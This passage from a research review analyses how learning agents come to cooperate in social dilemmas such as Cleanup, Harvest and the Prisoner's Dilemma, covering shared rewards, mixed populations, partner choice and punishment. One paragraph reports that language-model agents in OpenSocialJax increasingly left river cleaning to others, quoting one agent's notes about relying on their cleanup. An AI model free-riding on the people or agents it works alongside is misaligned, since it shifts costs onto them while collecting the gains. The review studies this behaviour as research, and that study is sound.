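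These results address only part of the objection about private rewards. During training, each agent still received a full record of what every other agent observed and did, and rival manufacturers might be just as unwilling to share that. The agents also mostly had the same tastes. When two of the five valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1, the others had no way to learn this from their own rewards. The group still cooperated, but the two ate about as many apples as everyone else and so earned about twice as much. Agents that observed the true rewards did not correct this difference.

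Inequity aversion was less reliable in larger groups when agents observed the true rewards. In Cleanup, the total fell from 820 apples with three agents to 345 with seven, even though every agent had the preference. Giving it to more agents therefore does not guarantee success. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an agent in a larger group has more agents who may be doing better than it, but they did not test this explanation.

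Mohamed and colleagues also tried to stop the same agents from making the sacrifice every time. In their Escape Room game, three of five agents must each give up a point to pull a lever at the same moment so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. Agents with social preferences learned to do this, but the same three pulled the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a running record of how much everyone had earned in past episodes, and made further gains worth less to an agent that was ahead. Inequity-averse agents with this record shared the role, and even the lowest earner gained more points than it gave up. The group's total fell from 17 to about 13 because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. In the corresponding runs with benevolent agents, exactly three pulled the lever on the first step 18% of the time, the rate expected by chance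 if each decided independently.

### Agents with one shared reward

Designers can also avoid conflicting motives by giving every agent the same reward. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) did this with a 120-billion-parameter language model. One copy acts as a chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, which are other copies with different instructions. They work together on tasks such as building software, and training reinforces everything they write according to the team's total reward, without estimating each agent's contribution.

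The share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered help to a teammate rose from 10% early in training to about 60% near the end. This reward gives a specialist as much for a teammate's success as for its own, so helping makes sense. But Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparison model on individual rewards, so other parts of the training may have contributed, such as the penalty for teams that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed. The plans and offers they counted also may not have led to better work.

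A shared reward can show how well agents cooperate when they have no conflict of interest. They still have to coordinate and work out whose actions mattered, and these difficulties can be serious. In Wei and colleagues' Cleanup, the pairs that learned from the average of both rewards left all the cleaning to one agent. Hughes and colleagues decided against a shared reward in their experiments partly because each agent then receives credit for things it had nothing to do with, a problem that grows with the size of the group.

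Avalon-M1 cannot show which agents would exploit others, because no agent in it can raise its own effective reward at a teammate's expense. Its specialists differ in role and information but not in preferences, so their helpfulness is little guide to how they would treat an agent with different aims.

Zarov and colleagues also tested the model at several points in training on games in which each copy had its own payoff. In a public goods game, average contributions rose from 49% of the endowment at step 50 to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150, and recovered to about half by the end of training at step 200. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. In a stag hunt, the share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the model's reasoning increasingly mentioned the safety of a guaranteed payoff. Learning to help teammates for a shared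 reward evidently did not produce a general willingness to trust others.

In a shared fishery, copies of the model asked for between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable catch, and the stock never collapsed. This is an easier test than Harvest because the instructions stated the sustainable quota, while Harvest agents have to discover how much they can safely eat.

Language models with individual rewards have done worse in a game closer to Cleanup. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), several frontier models played repeated trials in which each agent saw only its own apple rewards. They cleaned the river actively at first, but more and more of them left the work to others as the trials went on. One agent wrote in its notes: "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." An agent that sees only its own apples may not notice how many of them depend on others' cleaning. Guilt supplied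 this missing link between an act and its later effect for Hughes and colleagues' agents. *OpenSocialJax* and *Avalon-M1* use different models and tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of sharing a reward.

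## Is a mixed population better than a uniform one?

In most of the experiments on shared resources, every agent in a group had the same preference. In 2020, McKee and colleagues compared these uniform populations with mixed ones in HarvestPatch and Cleanup, and concluded that agents in mixed populations learn "particularly generalized, high-performing policies". The mixed populations had one large success, in Cleanup, but its cause is hard to identify because the experiment changed both how much agents cared about others and how much their preferences varied.

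### Thirty agents in groups of five

Each population had 30 independent learners. Five of them, chosen at random, played in each episode, so an agent's partners kept changing. All the agents used the penalty version of SVO, in which an agent loses reward for missing its target angle.

For each game, McKee and colleagues trained 12 uniform populations, four each with targets of 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, drawing the agents' targets from normal distributions. They used five means and four standard deviations between 5.6° and 11.3°, with four random seeds for each combination. The targets within a mixed population were still fairly similar. With a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, for example, about two thirds of the agents have targets between 67.5° and 82.5°, and almost none are close to selfish.

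The table gives the average total reward and the equality of its distribution, which ranges from 0 if one agent gets everything to 1 if all agents get the same amount. The totals appear to cover all 30 agents, because otherwise they would not fit the medians reported below.

| Population | Mean SVO | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
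| Uniform | 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1167.9 | 0.76 | 1938.5 | 0.87 |

In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists collected a third more than the best mixed populations but divided it far less equally. In Cleanup, the mixed populations with a mean of 75° collected more than three times as much as the uniform altruists and divided it more equally.

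### How altruists split into givers and takers

An equality score of 0.29 is about what we would see if nine of the 30 agents shared all the apples equally and the other 21 got none. This much inequality is surprising in a population where every agent prefers that the others have all the apples.

The penalty formula helps explain it. An agent with a target of 90° avoids the penalty only if it earns nothing while the others earn something. The agents cannot all do this, because some of them have to eat the apples. If they all earn the same, each misses its target by 45°. The populations resolved this conflict by splitting into a majority that supported the group, satisfying their preference for giving, and a few agents that ate the apples and incurred the penalty. McKee and colleagues describe the takers as shouldering the "burden" of being selfish.

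The same split appeared in smaller groups in Cleanup, both in Wei and colleagues' pairs that learned from the average of the two agents' rewards and among Mohamed and colleagues' benevolent agents. None of these agents had a stronger motive to clean than its partners, so the roles must have come from chance differences early in learning.

Such a division of labour can work in a fixed team, where the same cleaner and the same eater meet every time. It works less well when the group keeps changing, because McKee and colleagues report that their specialists kept to their roles whoever else was in their group. If nine of 30 agents were takers, about one in seven random groups of five would contain no takers and would leave its apples on the trees. Other groups would contain too many takers. McKee and colleagues are referring to this inflexibility when they say that uniform altruists fail to learn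 general policies.

### Total, median and the poorest agent

A population's total reward doesn't show how that reward is divided among the agents, so McKee and colleagues also compared the median, the reward of the middle-ranked agent. Averaged over all populations of each kind, the median in HarvestPatch was 27.8 for mixed populations and 15.8 for uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 for mixed populations and 4.2 for uniform ones.

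In HarvestPatch, uniform populations did better by average reward, but mixed ones did better by median reward. Dividing the totals in the table by 30 gives an average of about 31 per agent in uniform populations and 27 in mixed ones. The uniform average is higher only because of what a few takers collected. Rewards were nearly equal within the selfish and 45° populations, so their medians should be close to their averages of about 20 and 22. For the medians of the three uniform types to average 15.8, the median altruist must then have earned only about 6.

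The poorer half of a population could also lose everything without changing the median. Mohamed and colleagues use a stricter measure called Nash welfare, a kind of geometric mean that falls steeply when any agent is left with nothing. In Cleanup, their benevolent agents averaged about 300 apples each but had a Nash welfare of only 70. The inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards and a look-ahead shared the apples almost equally, so their average and their Nash welfare were both 270. In Harvest, benevolence raised the total but left Nash welfare below that of selfish agents.

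Those inequity-averse agents were a uniform group, so a preference for equality can keep a population from splitting into givers and takers even without variety. Wei and colleagues' pairs also support this, since they usually shared the cleaning once they cared about fairness as well. The results of McKee and colleagues count against populations of pure altruists, but not against uniform populations in general.

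### What agents with higher targets do differently

To see how the successful mixed populations worked, McKee and colleagues picked one for each game, both with a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. They recorded 100 episodes of each population and compared its agents.

In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents. Keeping apart protects the orchard because several agents eating in one patch can strip it before any of them moves on.

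In Cleanup, agents cleaned about 17 more units of pollution per episode for every 10° increase in their SVO target. Agents with higher targets also left for the river earlier, while there were still apples to eat. Those with lower targets tended to wait until few apples were in view, by which time the orchard had already deteriorated. This difference in timing remained after McKee and colleagues controlled for how often each agent made the trip.

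Restraint lowered these agents' earnings relative to the rest of their group, and a higher target lowered them further. A mixed population therefore still has agents that give more and agents that take more, but the roles now follow the agents' preferences and the differences are smaller. An equality score of 0.87 in Cleanup is consistent with some agents benefiting from others' cleaning, but it is too high for a few agents to have taken all the reward.

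*Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022), a review by DeepMind's game theory team, repeats the conclusion about mixed populations and adds that evolution may select for such variety because varied populations do well. In the experiments, however, agents that cared less about others earned more than their groupmates. If agents multiplied according to their own game reward, the less altruistic ones would spread and the average SVO would fall. Variety could survive only if competition between populations outweighed this effect, and the experiments had no such competition.

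### Is variety the cause?

The uniform and mixed populations share only one mean, 45°, so we can compare them only there without also changing how much the agents care about others. The differences are small. In HarvestPatch, the mixed populations collected 764.1 and the uniform ones 665.9, but the mixed totals had a standard deviation of 236.3, more than twice the gap. In Cleanup, both kinds of population failed, with totals of 6.3 for the mixed and 1.1 for the uniform, or about a fifth of an apple per agent at best.

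The large difference in Cleanup is between mixed populations with a mean of 75° and uniform populations at 90°. Those 15 degrees could matter a great deal on their own. An agent with a target of 75° escapes the penalty when it earns about 27% of what the others earn on average, so it has reason to eat a little, while an agent with a target of 90° would have to eat nothing to escape it. McKee and colleagues did not train a uniform population at 75°, which might therefore have cleaned the river and shared the apples about as well as the mixed ones did.

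The overall medians have the same weakness. In Cleanup, the populations with means of 60° and 75° collected more than 99% of the apples collected by all mixed populations. Comparing 14.4 with 4.2 therefore mainly compares these two groups with the uniform altruists.

A better test of variety is to compare mixed populations that have the same mean but different spreads. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread went with a slightly higher median when the mean was high (p = 0.030). In Cleanup, the game with the most impressive result for mixed populations, McKee and colleagues found no reliable effect of this kind (p = 0.30). But the smallest spread was 5.6°, so a little variety may be enough to settle who does what, and more may add nothing.

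McKee and colleagues tested several penalty strengths on uniform altruists and kept the one that gave the highest total, which favoured the uniform populations. The mixed populations still won in Cleanup, which makes that result more impressive. The same choice may have inflated the altruists' lead in HarvestPatch.

In a follow-up, *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) trained uniform and mixed populations of four agents with the same average target in HarvestPatch. All four agents in the uniform populations had a target of 45°, while those in the mixed populations had targets of 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°. The team measured how often two agents from the same population would choose different actions in the same situation, which was 0.37 for the mixed populations and 0.30 for the uniform ones.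 Agents with no SVO also scored 0.30. Different preferences therefore made the agents behave more differently, though much of the variation was present without them. The team reported only this measure for these populations, not how many apples the agents collected, so the study didn't show whether variety helps.

### Meeting strangers

The claim that agents from mixed populations are more general also needs evidence from play with unfamiliar agents. In 2020, McKee and colleagues inferred generality from the median reward within each population. Their agents played in changing groups, but every groupmate came from the 30 agents they had trained with, so an agent could do well in these groups and still do badly with others.

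In 2021, McKee and colleagues did test agents with others they had not trained with, placing one agent from one population with five from another in HarvestPatch. The agents had the same preferences, and variety came from training more of them side by side. As populations grew from one agent to eight, the chance that two agents would act differently rose from 0 to 0.49, but rewards did not improve. Agents trained only with copies of themselves earned 191.6, and agents from populations of eight earned 184.2, a difference well within the noise.

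The same change helped in two other games. In Overcooked, where two cooks share every reward, the score rose from 199.5 to 302.9. In Capture the Flag, where two teams compete, larger populations produced steadily stronger players. In a traffic game, where agents must avoid collisions, population size made no difference. Varied training partners therefore helped in two of the four games, but not in the only social dilemma among them.

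An agent's reward among strangers is also harder to interpret in a social dilemma. The team varied the number of training maps. In HarvestPatch, agents scored highest when they had trained on one map and joined a group trained on 10,000, and lowest when the reverse was true. Broad training seems to have helped an agent's companions more than the agent itself, perhaps because it taught agents to leave more apples for others. If so, an agent's own score would be a poor measure of how well it cooperates.

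### A selfish learner among varied bots

Madhushani and colleagues tested whether training with partners who have different preferences prepares a selfish agent well for meeting strangers later. They froze their four trained agents, with SVOs from −15° to 75°, so that these "bots" no longer learned. They then trained a new agent, rewarded only for its own points, against the bots. For comparison, they trained another agent against four selfish bots.

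Each learner then played with partners it had never seen, taken from a standard set of tests called Melting Pot. There were ten test scenarios for the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. Some partners always cooperated or always defected, some played versions of tit-for-tat, and some cooperated until the learner defected once or twice, then defected for the rest of the episode. In each scenario, the best agent in the comparison scored 1 and the worst scored 0.

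The table shows average scores over three random seeds. The last two columns are for learners that also trained against earlier, less skilled versions of the same bots, a method called fictitious co-play.

| Game | Varied bots | Selfish bots | Varied bots and earlier versions | Selfish bots and earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.847 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.668 | 0.723 |
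| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.846 |

In the Stag Hunt, selfish bots always defect, so a learner that trains with them has no reason to do anything else. The varied bots include cooperators and defectors. The learner that trained with them learned to cooperate with cooperators and usually defect against defectors, which is the best reply to each, and it did slightly better with strangers than the learner trained with selfish bots. Madhushani and colleagues treat its occasional cooperation with partners that always defected as harmless, but in their payoff matrix it earns 0 instead of 2.

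In Chicken, the learner trained with the varied bots again adapted to its partner, defecting against cooperators to earn 5 instead of 3 and tending to cooperate with defectors. The learner trained with the selfish bots mixed the two moves regardless of its partner, yet it scored higher. Madhushani and colleagues attribute this to the test partners, most of which defected or leaned towards defection. Against a partner that cooperates 40% of the time, cooperating earns 2.4 on average and defecting earns 2. The learner trained with the selfish bots cooperated with such partners more often than the other learner did. A test with more unconditional cooperators could have reversed the ranking.

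### Why variety taught nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, some of the varied bots always defected and the others always cooperated. A selfish learner earns more by defecting against both kinds, so it has no reason to find out which kind it is facing. It therefore learned to defect every time, whether it trained with the varied bots or the selfish ones.

Learning to defect lowers an agent's total reward when its partner reacts to its moves. Over ten encounters with tit-for-tat, a constant defector earns 14 (5 once and 1 nine times), while a constant cooperator earns 30. In six of the ten test scenarios, the partner's moves depended on what the learner had done.

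Adding bots at other angles would probably not have helped. A learner in this game would need to see partners return cooperation and punish defection, and no angle in the cosine formula that Madhushani and colleagues used makes an agent do both. Bots with enough guilt do, so they would have been better training partners. The learner needs partners that respond to its actions, which is also the idea behind training methods that teach agents to adapt within an episode.

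In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both learners always defected, so they should have scored about the same, but the one trained on selfish bots scored 0.039 higher. Madhushani and colleagues do not explain why. In the Stag Hunt, the learner trained on varied bots was ahead by only 0.020. If two learners that behave alike can differ by 0.039 over three seeds, a gap about half that size is weak evidence that varied partners help.

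The last two columns of the table weaken the case further. When the learners also trained against earlier versions of the bots, they scored higher with selfish bots than with varied ones in all four games. In Externality Mushrooms, varying the partners' skill helped far more than varying their preferences. Adding earlier versions of the selfish bots raised the score from 0.612 to 0.846, while replacing the selfish bots with varied ones raised it only to 0.619.

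### How much a Melting Pot score reveals

A later analysis, *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), raises doubts about the tests themselves. It studies a contest in which 23 teams submitted agents to be tested on 51 unseen Melting Pot scenarios. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it called for, such as returning favours or following a convention. From the scores, the paper estimates how likely each entry was to have each ability, and how well it did when a scenario called for none of them.

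The leading entries stood out mainly in scenarios that needed no social ability. Some lower-scoring entries appeared better at reciprocity and following conventions. The winner used rules its makers had written by hand for each environment. An agent can therefore score well with strangers through general competence or knowledge of the game, even if it has little skill at cooperation.

The estimates are rough because few scenarios tested some of the abilities, and Tešić and colleagues kept only seven of the 16 labels after removing duplicates and those that were not associated with lower scores. Still, the problem they describe would also affect Madhushani and colleagues' results. In Chicken, the learner that paid less attention to its partner did better because of the mix of partners in the test.

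### Other kinds of variety

Most of the newest work on varied populations doesn't vary how much agents care about each other. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) studies games in which the players share all rewards. In a foraging task, agents that had trained in varied environments performed worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves. The drop was smaller for agents that had also trained with varied partners. This agrees with the earlier result in Overcooked, but the findings don't show whether variety helps in a social dilemma, because these agents have no motive to exploit each other.

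In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), the agents differ in how fast they learn. Each has one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperates and another after its partner defects, and adjusts both with experience. In simulated populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, cooperation was more likely to take over when learning rates varied more. Differences in learning rate can promote cooperation even among agents with the same preferences, which is another reason to hold learning rates fixed when testing the effect of preferences.

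Agents can also differ in whose rewards they count. Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, place agents in a network and add the rewards of each agent's neighbours to its own. All the agents follow the same rule, but their positions give them different effective rewards. In a five-agent star network, the central agent counts the rewards of all five agents, while each outer agent counts only its own and the central agent's.

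Gao and Ventresca's results show who gains in a mixed population, although they did not set out to compare mixed and uniform ones. They report an index that weights each agent's reward by how well its position connects the others. In a star network, only the middle agent has any weight, 0.75, so its share of the apples is the index divided by 0.75. The index in Harvest was 0.023, so the middle agent, which cared about everyone, got about 3% of the apples, compared with an equal share of 20%.

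## What changes when agents can choose their partners?

In the experiments so far, chance or the researchers decided which agents met, so an agent that defected had as many partners as one that cooperated. If agents choose their own partners, even a selfish agent may have a reason to cooperate, because others may avoid an agent with a record of defecting. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) showed that partner choice can be enough to make purely selfish learners cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

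### From defection to cooperation

In their game, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In every episode, each agent sees every other agent's last move and picks one of them for a single round. The chosen agent cannot refuse, so popular agents play several rounds. Each agent has one neural network for choosing partners and another for choosing moves, and both learn only from the game's payoffs.

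At first, almost all the agents learn to defect, because they cannot yet tell good partners from bad ones and so a good record brings no benefit. From about episode 2,500, they pick partners that cooperated last time and defect against them. This makes cooperators popular, and some of their extra games are with other cooperators. Agents also begin to defect against partners with a bad record, and exploitation falls steeply from about episode 5,000. By episode 7,500, tit-for-tat is spreading. Mutual cooperation becomes the most common outcome at about episode 10,000, when 90% of the chosen partners have cooperated in their last game. After episode 15,000, it accounts for most games. When Anastassacos and colleagues paired the agents at random, the agents learned to defect and kept defecting.

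A good record becomes valuable when agents can choose their partners. Suppose each agent picks one partner per episode and all the other agents always cooperate. With random pairing, an agent is also picked once on average, so a defector plays two rounds and earns 8 points, while a cooperator earns 6. If the others avoid agents with a bad record, the defector plays only the round in which it picks the partner, and earns 4. If that partner plays tit-for-tat instead of always cooperating, the defector earns only 1.

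Tit-for-tat agents discourage defection by punishing it, but this makes other agents less likely to choose them as partners. An agent's record shows its last move but not who it was playing, so a tit-for-tat agent that has just punished a defector looks like a defector itself. Around episode 7,500, agents that always cooperated therefore earned more than tit-for-tat agents, although they relied on the tit-for-tat agents to make defection unprofitable.

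The result also depends on how often agents try random moves. With more random moves, the population went through these stages faster but ended up less cooperative. With too few, it did not reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

### What agents know about each other

A good record is useful only if potential partners can see it. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) tested agents that remembered only the last move each other agent had made against them. An agent could then exploit one partner without making the others less willing to choose it, and exploitation became the most common outcome. Fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation, rising to just over 40% if agents also learned about partners that had picked them. But when one randomly chosen agent watched each game and remembered both moves, more than 90% of games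 in a population of 30 ended in mutual cooperation.

More information can also make cooperation harder. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) repeated the partner-choice experiment with 32 agents and 20 random seeds. Agents again learned to cooperate when they saw only each other's last move. When they could also see who each agent was, mutual cooperation fell below 30%. Son and colleagues' explanation is that a defector needs to learn only that it can exploit one particular agent, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against each of its exploiters separately. When agents could see both identities and the last five or ten moves, mutual cooperation rose above 50%, because they relied more on behaviour and less on identity.

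Without identities, a longer record of past moves slowed cooperation down. A defector that sees five or ten moves can tell an agent that always cooperates from a tit-for-tat agent, so it picks victims that are unlikely to retaliate. One move is not enough to distinguish them because a tit-for-tat agent may also have cooperated last time.

Agents that cannot see a potential partner's record may have to judge by appearance. *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) models some agents that choose partners only by visible attributes and others that also watch how everyone behaves and then choose only cooperators. In this model, agents that process more information earn more.

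### Leaving a bad partner

Sometimes an agent can't pick its next partner but can leave its current one. In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) studied selfish agents that could leave a partner and receive a random new one. Under Out-for-Tat, a well-known rule for this situation, an agent leaves partners that defect and stays with those that cooperate.

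In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) showed that agents can learn this rule even when they know nothing about a new partner. Their 20 agents learned to defect in the first round with a new partner and stay anyway. From the second round on, they mostly cooperated and often left partners that defected. The population took about a million episodes to settle into this pattern.

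The early defection makes it less profitable to exploit a partner and move on. In this game, an agent earns 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If new partners cooperated immediately, an agent could earn 5 every round by defecting and leaving. When new partners defect in the first round, that agent earns 1 and then at most 5, an average of at most 3 per round. Some partners will retaliate in the second round instead of cooperating, which lowers the average further. Agents in a lasting cooperative pair each earn 3 per round after the first round.

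In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, May 2026), the same team worked out mathematically when such rules help. Each agent in their model has a single probability of cooperating, which it adjusts by policy gradient. An agent gains b when its partner cooperates and gives up c when it cooperates itself. Under their version of Out-for-Tat, a pair stays together only if both agents cooperate.

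Suppose an episode has two rounds. Cooperating in both costs 2c, but cooperating in the first can keep a good partner for the second. If the first partner cooperates with probability y, and the population average is μ, the chance of meeting cooperation in the second round is:

- after cooperating: y × y + (1 − y) × μ
- after defecting: μ

Averaged over all possible partners, the difference between these is the variance of y, a measure of how much agents differ in their tendency to cooperate. The total advantage of cooperating is therefore

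b × variance − 2c

For example, suppose half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10%. The variance is 0.16, so with b = 3 and c = 0.1, an agent gains 0.48 and loses 0.2 by cooperating. If every agent instead cooperates half the time, the variance is zero. A partner the agent keeps is then no better than a new one, so cooperating gains it nothing and it still loses 0.2.

Differences in behaviour among the agents are therefore essential here, even though they all have the same payoffs and so the same preferences. Learning itself can produce these differences. In one set of simulations, Russell and colleagues started 1,000 agents with a variance of 0.05, for which the formula gives a loss of 0.05. A group of cooperators still emerged, probably because chance differences in experience spread the agents out. When all the agents started with the same policy, a higher learning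 rate had this effect.

A rule that keeps pairs together only if both defect gives the same advantage over two rounds, because it keeps defectors paired with each other. Always staying and always leaving both end in general defection. Neither successful rule makes everyone cooperate, and in the long run the population splits into cooperators and defectors. The model's agents can't play tit-for-tat, because they ignore their partners' moves when choosing their own. Partner choice therefore helps only by sorting agents, whereas the agents in the earlier experiments could also retaliate.

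### Adding punishment

An agent that retaliates against a defector by defecting gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The main drawback is that its record gets worse. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) gave agents a separate way to punish, and designed the records so that punishing a defector would improve the punisher's own.

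Each population had five selfish agents and played for 2,000 episodes. Agents chose their partners in some populations and were paired at random in others. Each pair played ten rounds per episode. After every round, an agent could be punished by its partner (direct punishment), by agents outside the pair (third-party punishment), or by both. Each agent had a public reputation score that rose by 1 when it cooperated and fell by 1 when it defected. Punishing a defector added 2 to the punisher's score, and punishing a cooperator subtracted 3.

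An agent that punished another lost 10 points, and its target lost 3. In one version, an agent that punished a defector got 7 points back, which cut its loss to 3. No population learned to punish, and all ended in defection, even with partner choice. The prospect of better partners evidently did not make up for the loss. The envious agents in Harvest did accept a loss to fine others, but their envy gave them a reason to do so that these selfish agents lack.

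In the other version, punishing a defector returned 12 points, a net gain of 2, and every population learned to cooperate. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and the two together led to the most. But populations with both kinds of punishment had the lowest total reward, while those with direct punishment and partner choice had the highest.

The difference comes from agents mistakenly punishing cooperators. Punishing a defector reduces the two agents' combined score by 1 point, because the punisher gains 2 and the target loses 3, but punishing a cooperator reduces it by 13. With direct punishment, defection lasted long enough for agents to learn to punish only defectors, but cooperation spread so quickly with third-party punishment that agents had less chance to learn this and kept punishing some cooperators.

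Partner choice made less difference than the reward for punishing. Under direct punishment, it raised cooperation somewhat and made it fluctuate less, but under third-party punishment it slowed learning slightly. These populations' success therefore depended heavily on the 12-point reward, which came from the environment and not from the punished agent. The researchers also decided in advance which punishments would earn a reward.

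### When agents don't all prefer cooperators

A selfish agent always earns more with a cooperator, whether it cooperates itself (3 instead of 0) or defects (4 instead of 1). The results on partner choice among selfish learners depend on this shared preference for cooperators, because it makes partners with a good record attractive. The punishment experiments with partner choice also depend on it, and in all of them agents learned to pick cooperators almost every time. Russell and colleagues' mathematical result doesn't need this preference, but only because they impose the rule for leaving, which agents with other motives might not choose to follow.

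In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) tested partner choice among agents with different motives. They used the selfish, utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness agents from their earlier experiments with pairs, and added four antisocial opposites. The anti-utilitarian agent is rewarded for minimizing the total payoff, the malicious deontological agent for defecting on a partner that cooperated last time, the inequality agent for unequal payoffs, and the aggression agent for every defection.

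The reward formulas are enough to work out which partner each type should prefer. The table uses the same payoffs as Anastassacos and colleagues and assumes that partners repeat their last move.

| Agent | Its own move | Effective reward with a cooperator | Effective reward with a defector | Better partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | D | 4 | 1 | cooperator |
| Utilitarian | C | 6 | 4 | cooperator |
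| Deontological | C, with occasional random moves | −0.125 | 0 | defector |
| Equality | C | 1 | 0 | cooperator |
| Equality | D | 0 | 1 | defector |
| Kindness | C | 5 | 5 | either |
| Anti-utilitarian | D | −4 | −2 | defector |
| Malicious deontological | D | 5 | 0 | cooperator |
| Inequality | C | 0 | 1 | defector |
| Inequality | D | 1 | 0 | cooperator |
| Aggression | D | 5 | 5 | either |

Only the selfish, utilitarian and malicious deontological agents prefer a cooperative partner regardless of their own move, and two of the three gain most by exploiting that partner. In a mixed population, an agent with a record of cooperation may therefore attract partners who would exploit it, or no partners at all.

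Tennant and colleagues built nine populations of 16 agents, each with eight agents of one type and one agent of each of the other eight types. As in the 2019 experiment, every agent saw the others' last moves, picked a partner once per episode, and learned with separate deep Q-networks for choosing partners and for playing. Each population played for 30,000 episodes, and the team repeated this 20 times.

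Cooperation was highest, at about 70%, in the populations with a utilitarian or kind majority. Ten of the 16 agents in each population were utilitarian, kind or deontological, and these types learn to cooperate almost all the time, so we would expect a rate nearly that high from the make-up of the populations alone. The result is therefore little evidence that partner choice made the other agents more cooperative. Cooperation was lowest where anti-utilitarian agents were the majority, since mutual defection gives them the low total payoff they want.

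Selfish agents mostly defected, even when they were the majority. With the same payoffs, Anastassacos and colleagues' all-selfish population learned to cooperate. A likely reason for the difference is that a mixed population always contains some agents that cooperate without retaliating. Selfish agents also lost little popularity by defecting, since many other types picked them about as often as they picked anyone else.

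Selfish agents cooperated most, nearly 40% of the time, in the population with a majority of equality agents. With a utilitarian majority, their cooperation fell to 10% in the second half of training. This makes sense if equality agents tend to match their partner's last move, because a selfish agent then has to cooperate to get cooperation in return. Utilitarian agents cooperate whatever their partner does. But mutual defection also satisfies equality agents, and they cooperated only about 40% of the time, so the population with an equality majority was one of the less cooperative ones.

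### Why the deontological agents chose defectors

When most agents were deontological, overall cooperation was only about 60%, although the deontological agents learned to cooperate almost every time. They tended to choose anti-utilitarian and aggression agents, which reliably defected against them.

Their reward explains this choice. A deontological agent loses 5 points for defecting on a partner that cooperated in its last game. Like all the agents, it moves at random 5% of the time, and half of those moves are defections. With a partner that just cooperated, it therefore has a 2.5% chance of losing 5 points, an average loss of 0.125. It loses more early in training, before it has learned to cooperate. With a partner that just defected, it cannot break its rule, so it loses nothing. The network that chooses partners learns from the same reward, so it learns to choose defectors.

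Being exploited does not correct the mistake, because game payoffs are not part of the deontological agent's effective reward. It gets 0 points from the game instead of the 3 it could have earned with another cooperator, but it has no immediate reason to defect in return. The aggression agent gets 4 points for exploiting its partner, plus its own bonus for defecting. The usual incentive is reversed, because a bad record makes an agent more popular with half the population.

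The deontological agents had the lowest game reward of any type, but their own reward, which they learned from, was high in many populations, especially where they were the majority. The anti-utilitarian agents in the same population earned especially high game rewards by exploiting deontological agents. Their own reward was low, however, because exploitation produces a total of 4 points and they would have preferred the total of 2 from mutual defection. They tried to avoid the deontological agents and picked the aggression agent instead. How well an agent satisfies its preference can therefore differ greatly from how well it does in the game.

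Making the penalty smaller would not solve the problem. Tennant and colleagues found that smaller values did not change their overall results, which fits the calculation above, since any penalty makes cooperators the riskier choice. Giving the agent a small interest in its own payoff might work better. If a tenth of its game payoff counted towards its reward, it would still lose far more than it gained by defecting on a cooperator, but it would do better by defecting against defectors. A cooperative partner would be worth about 0.18 to it, compared with 0.10 for a defector. In a single game, at least, it would then have reason to choose cooperators and play tit-for-tat. Tennant and colleagues plan to study such combinations of moral and selfish motives but have not tested them in these populations.

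## What happens when one agent depends more on the others?

An agent that can replace a bad partner depends on that partner less than an agent that has to stay. Often only one side can do this. For example, a supplier that has built special tools for one buyer cannot easily sell elsewhere, while the buyer may have several suppliers. To see how this affects learning agents, we need to separate three things that some models merge: how strongly the agents affect each other's results, whether they do so equally, and how much each cares about the other. The first two are facts about the situation, while the third is a preference.

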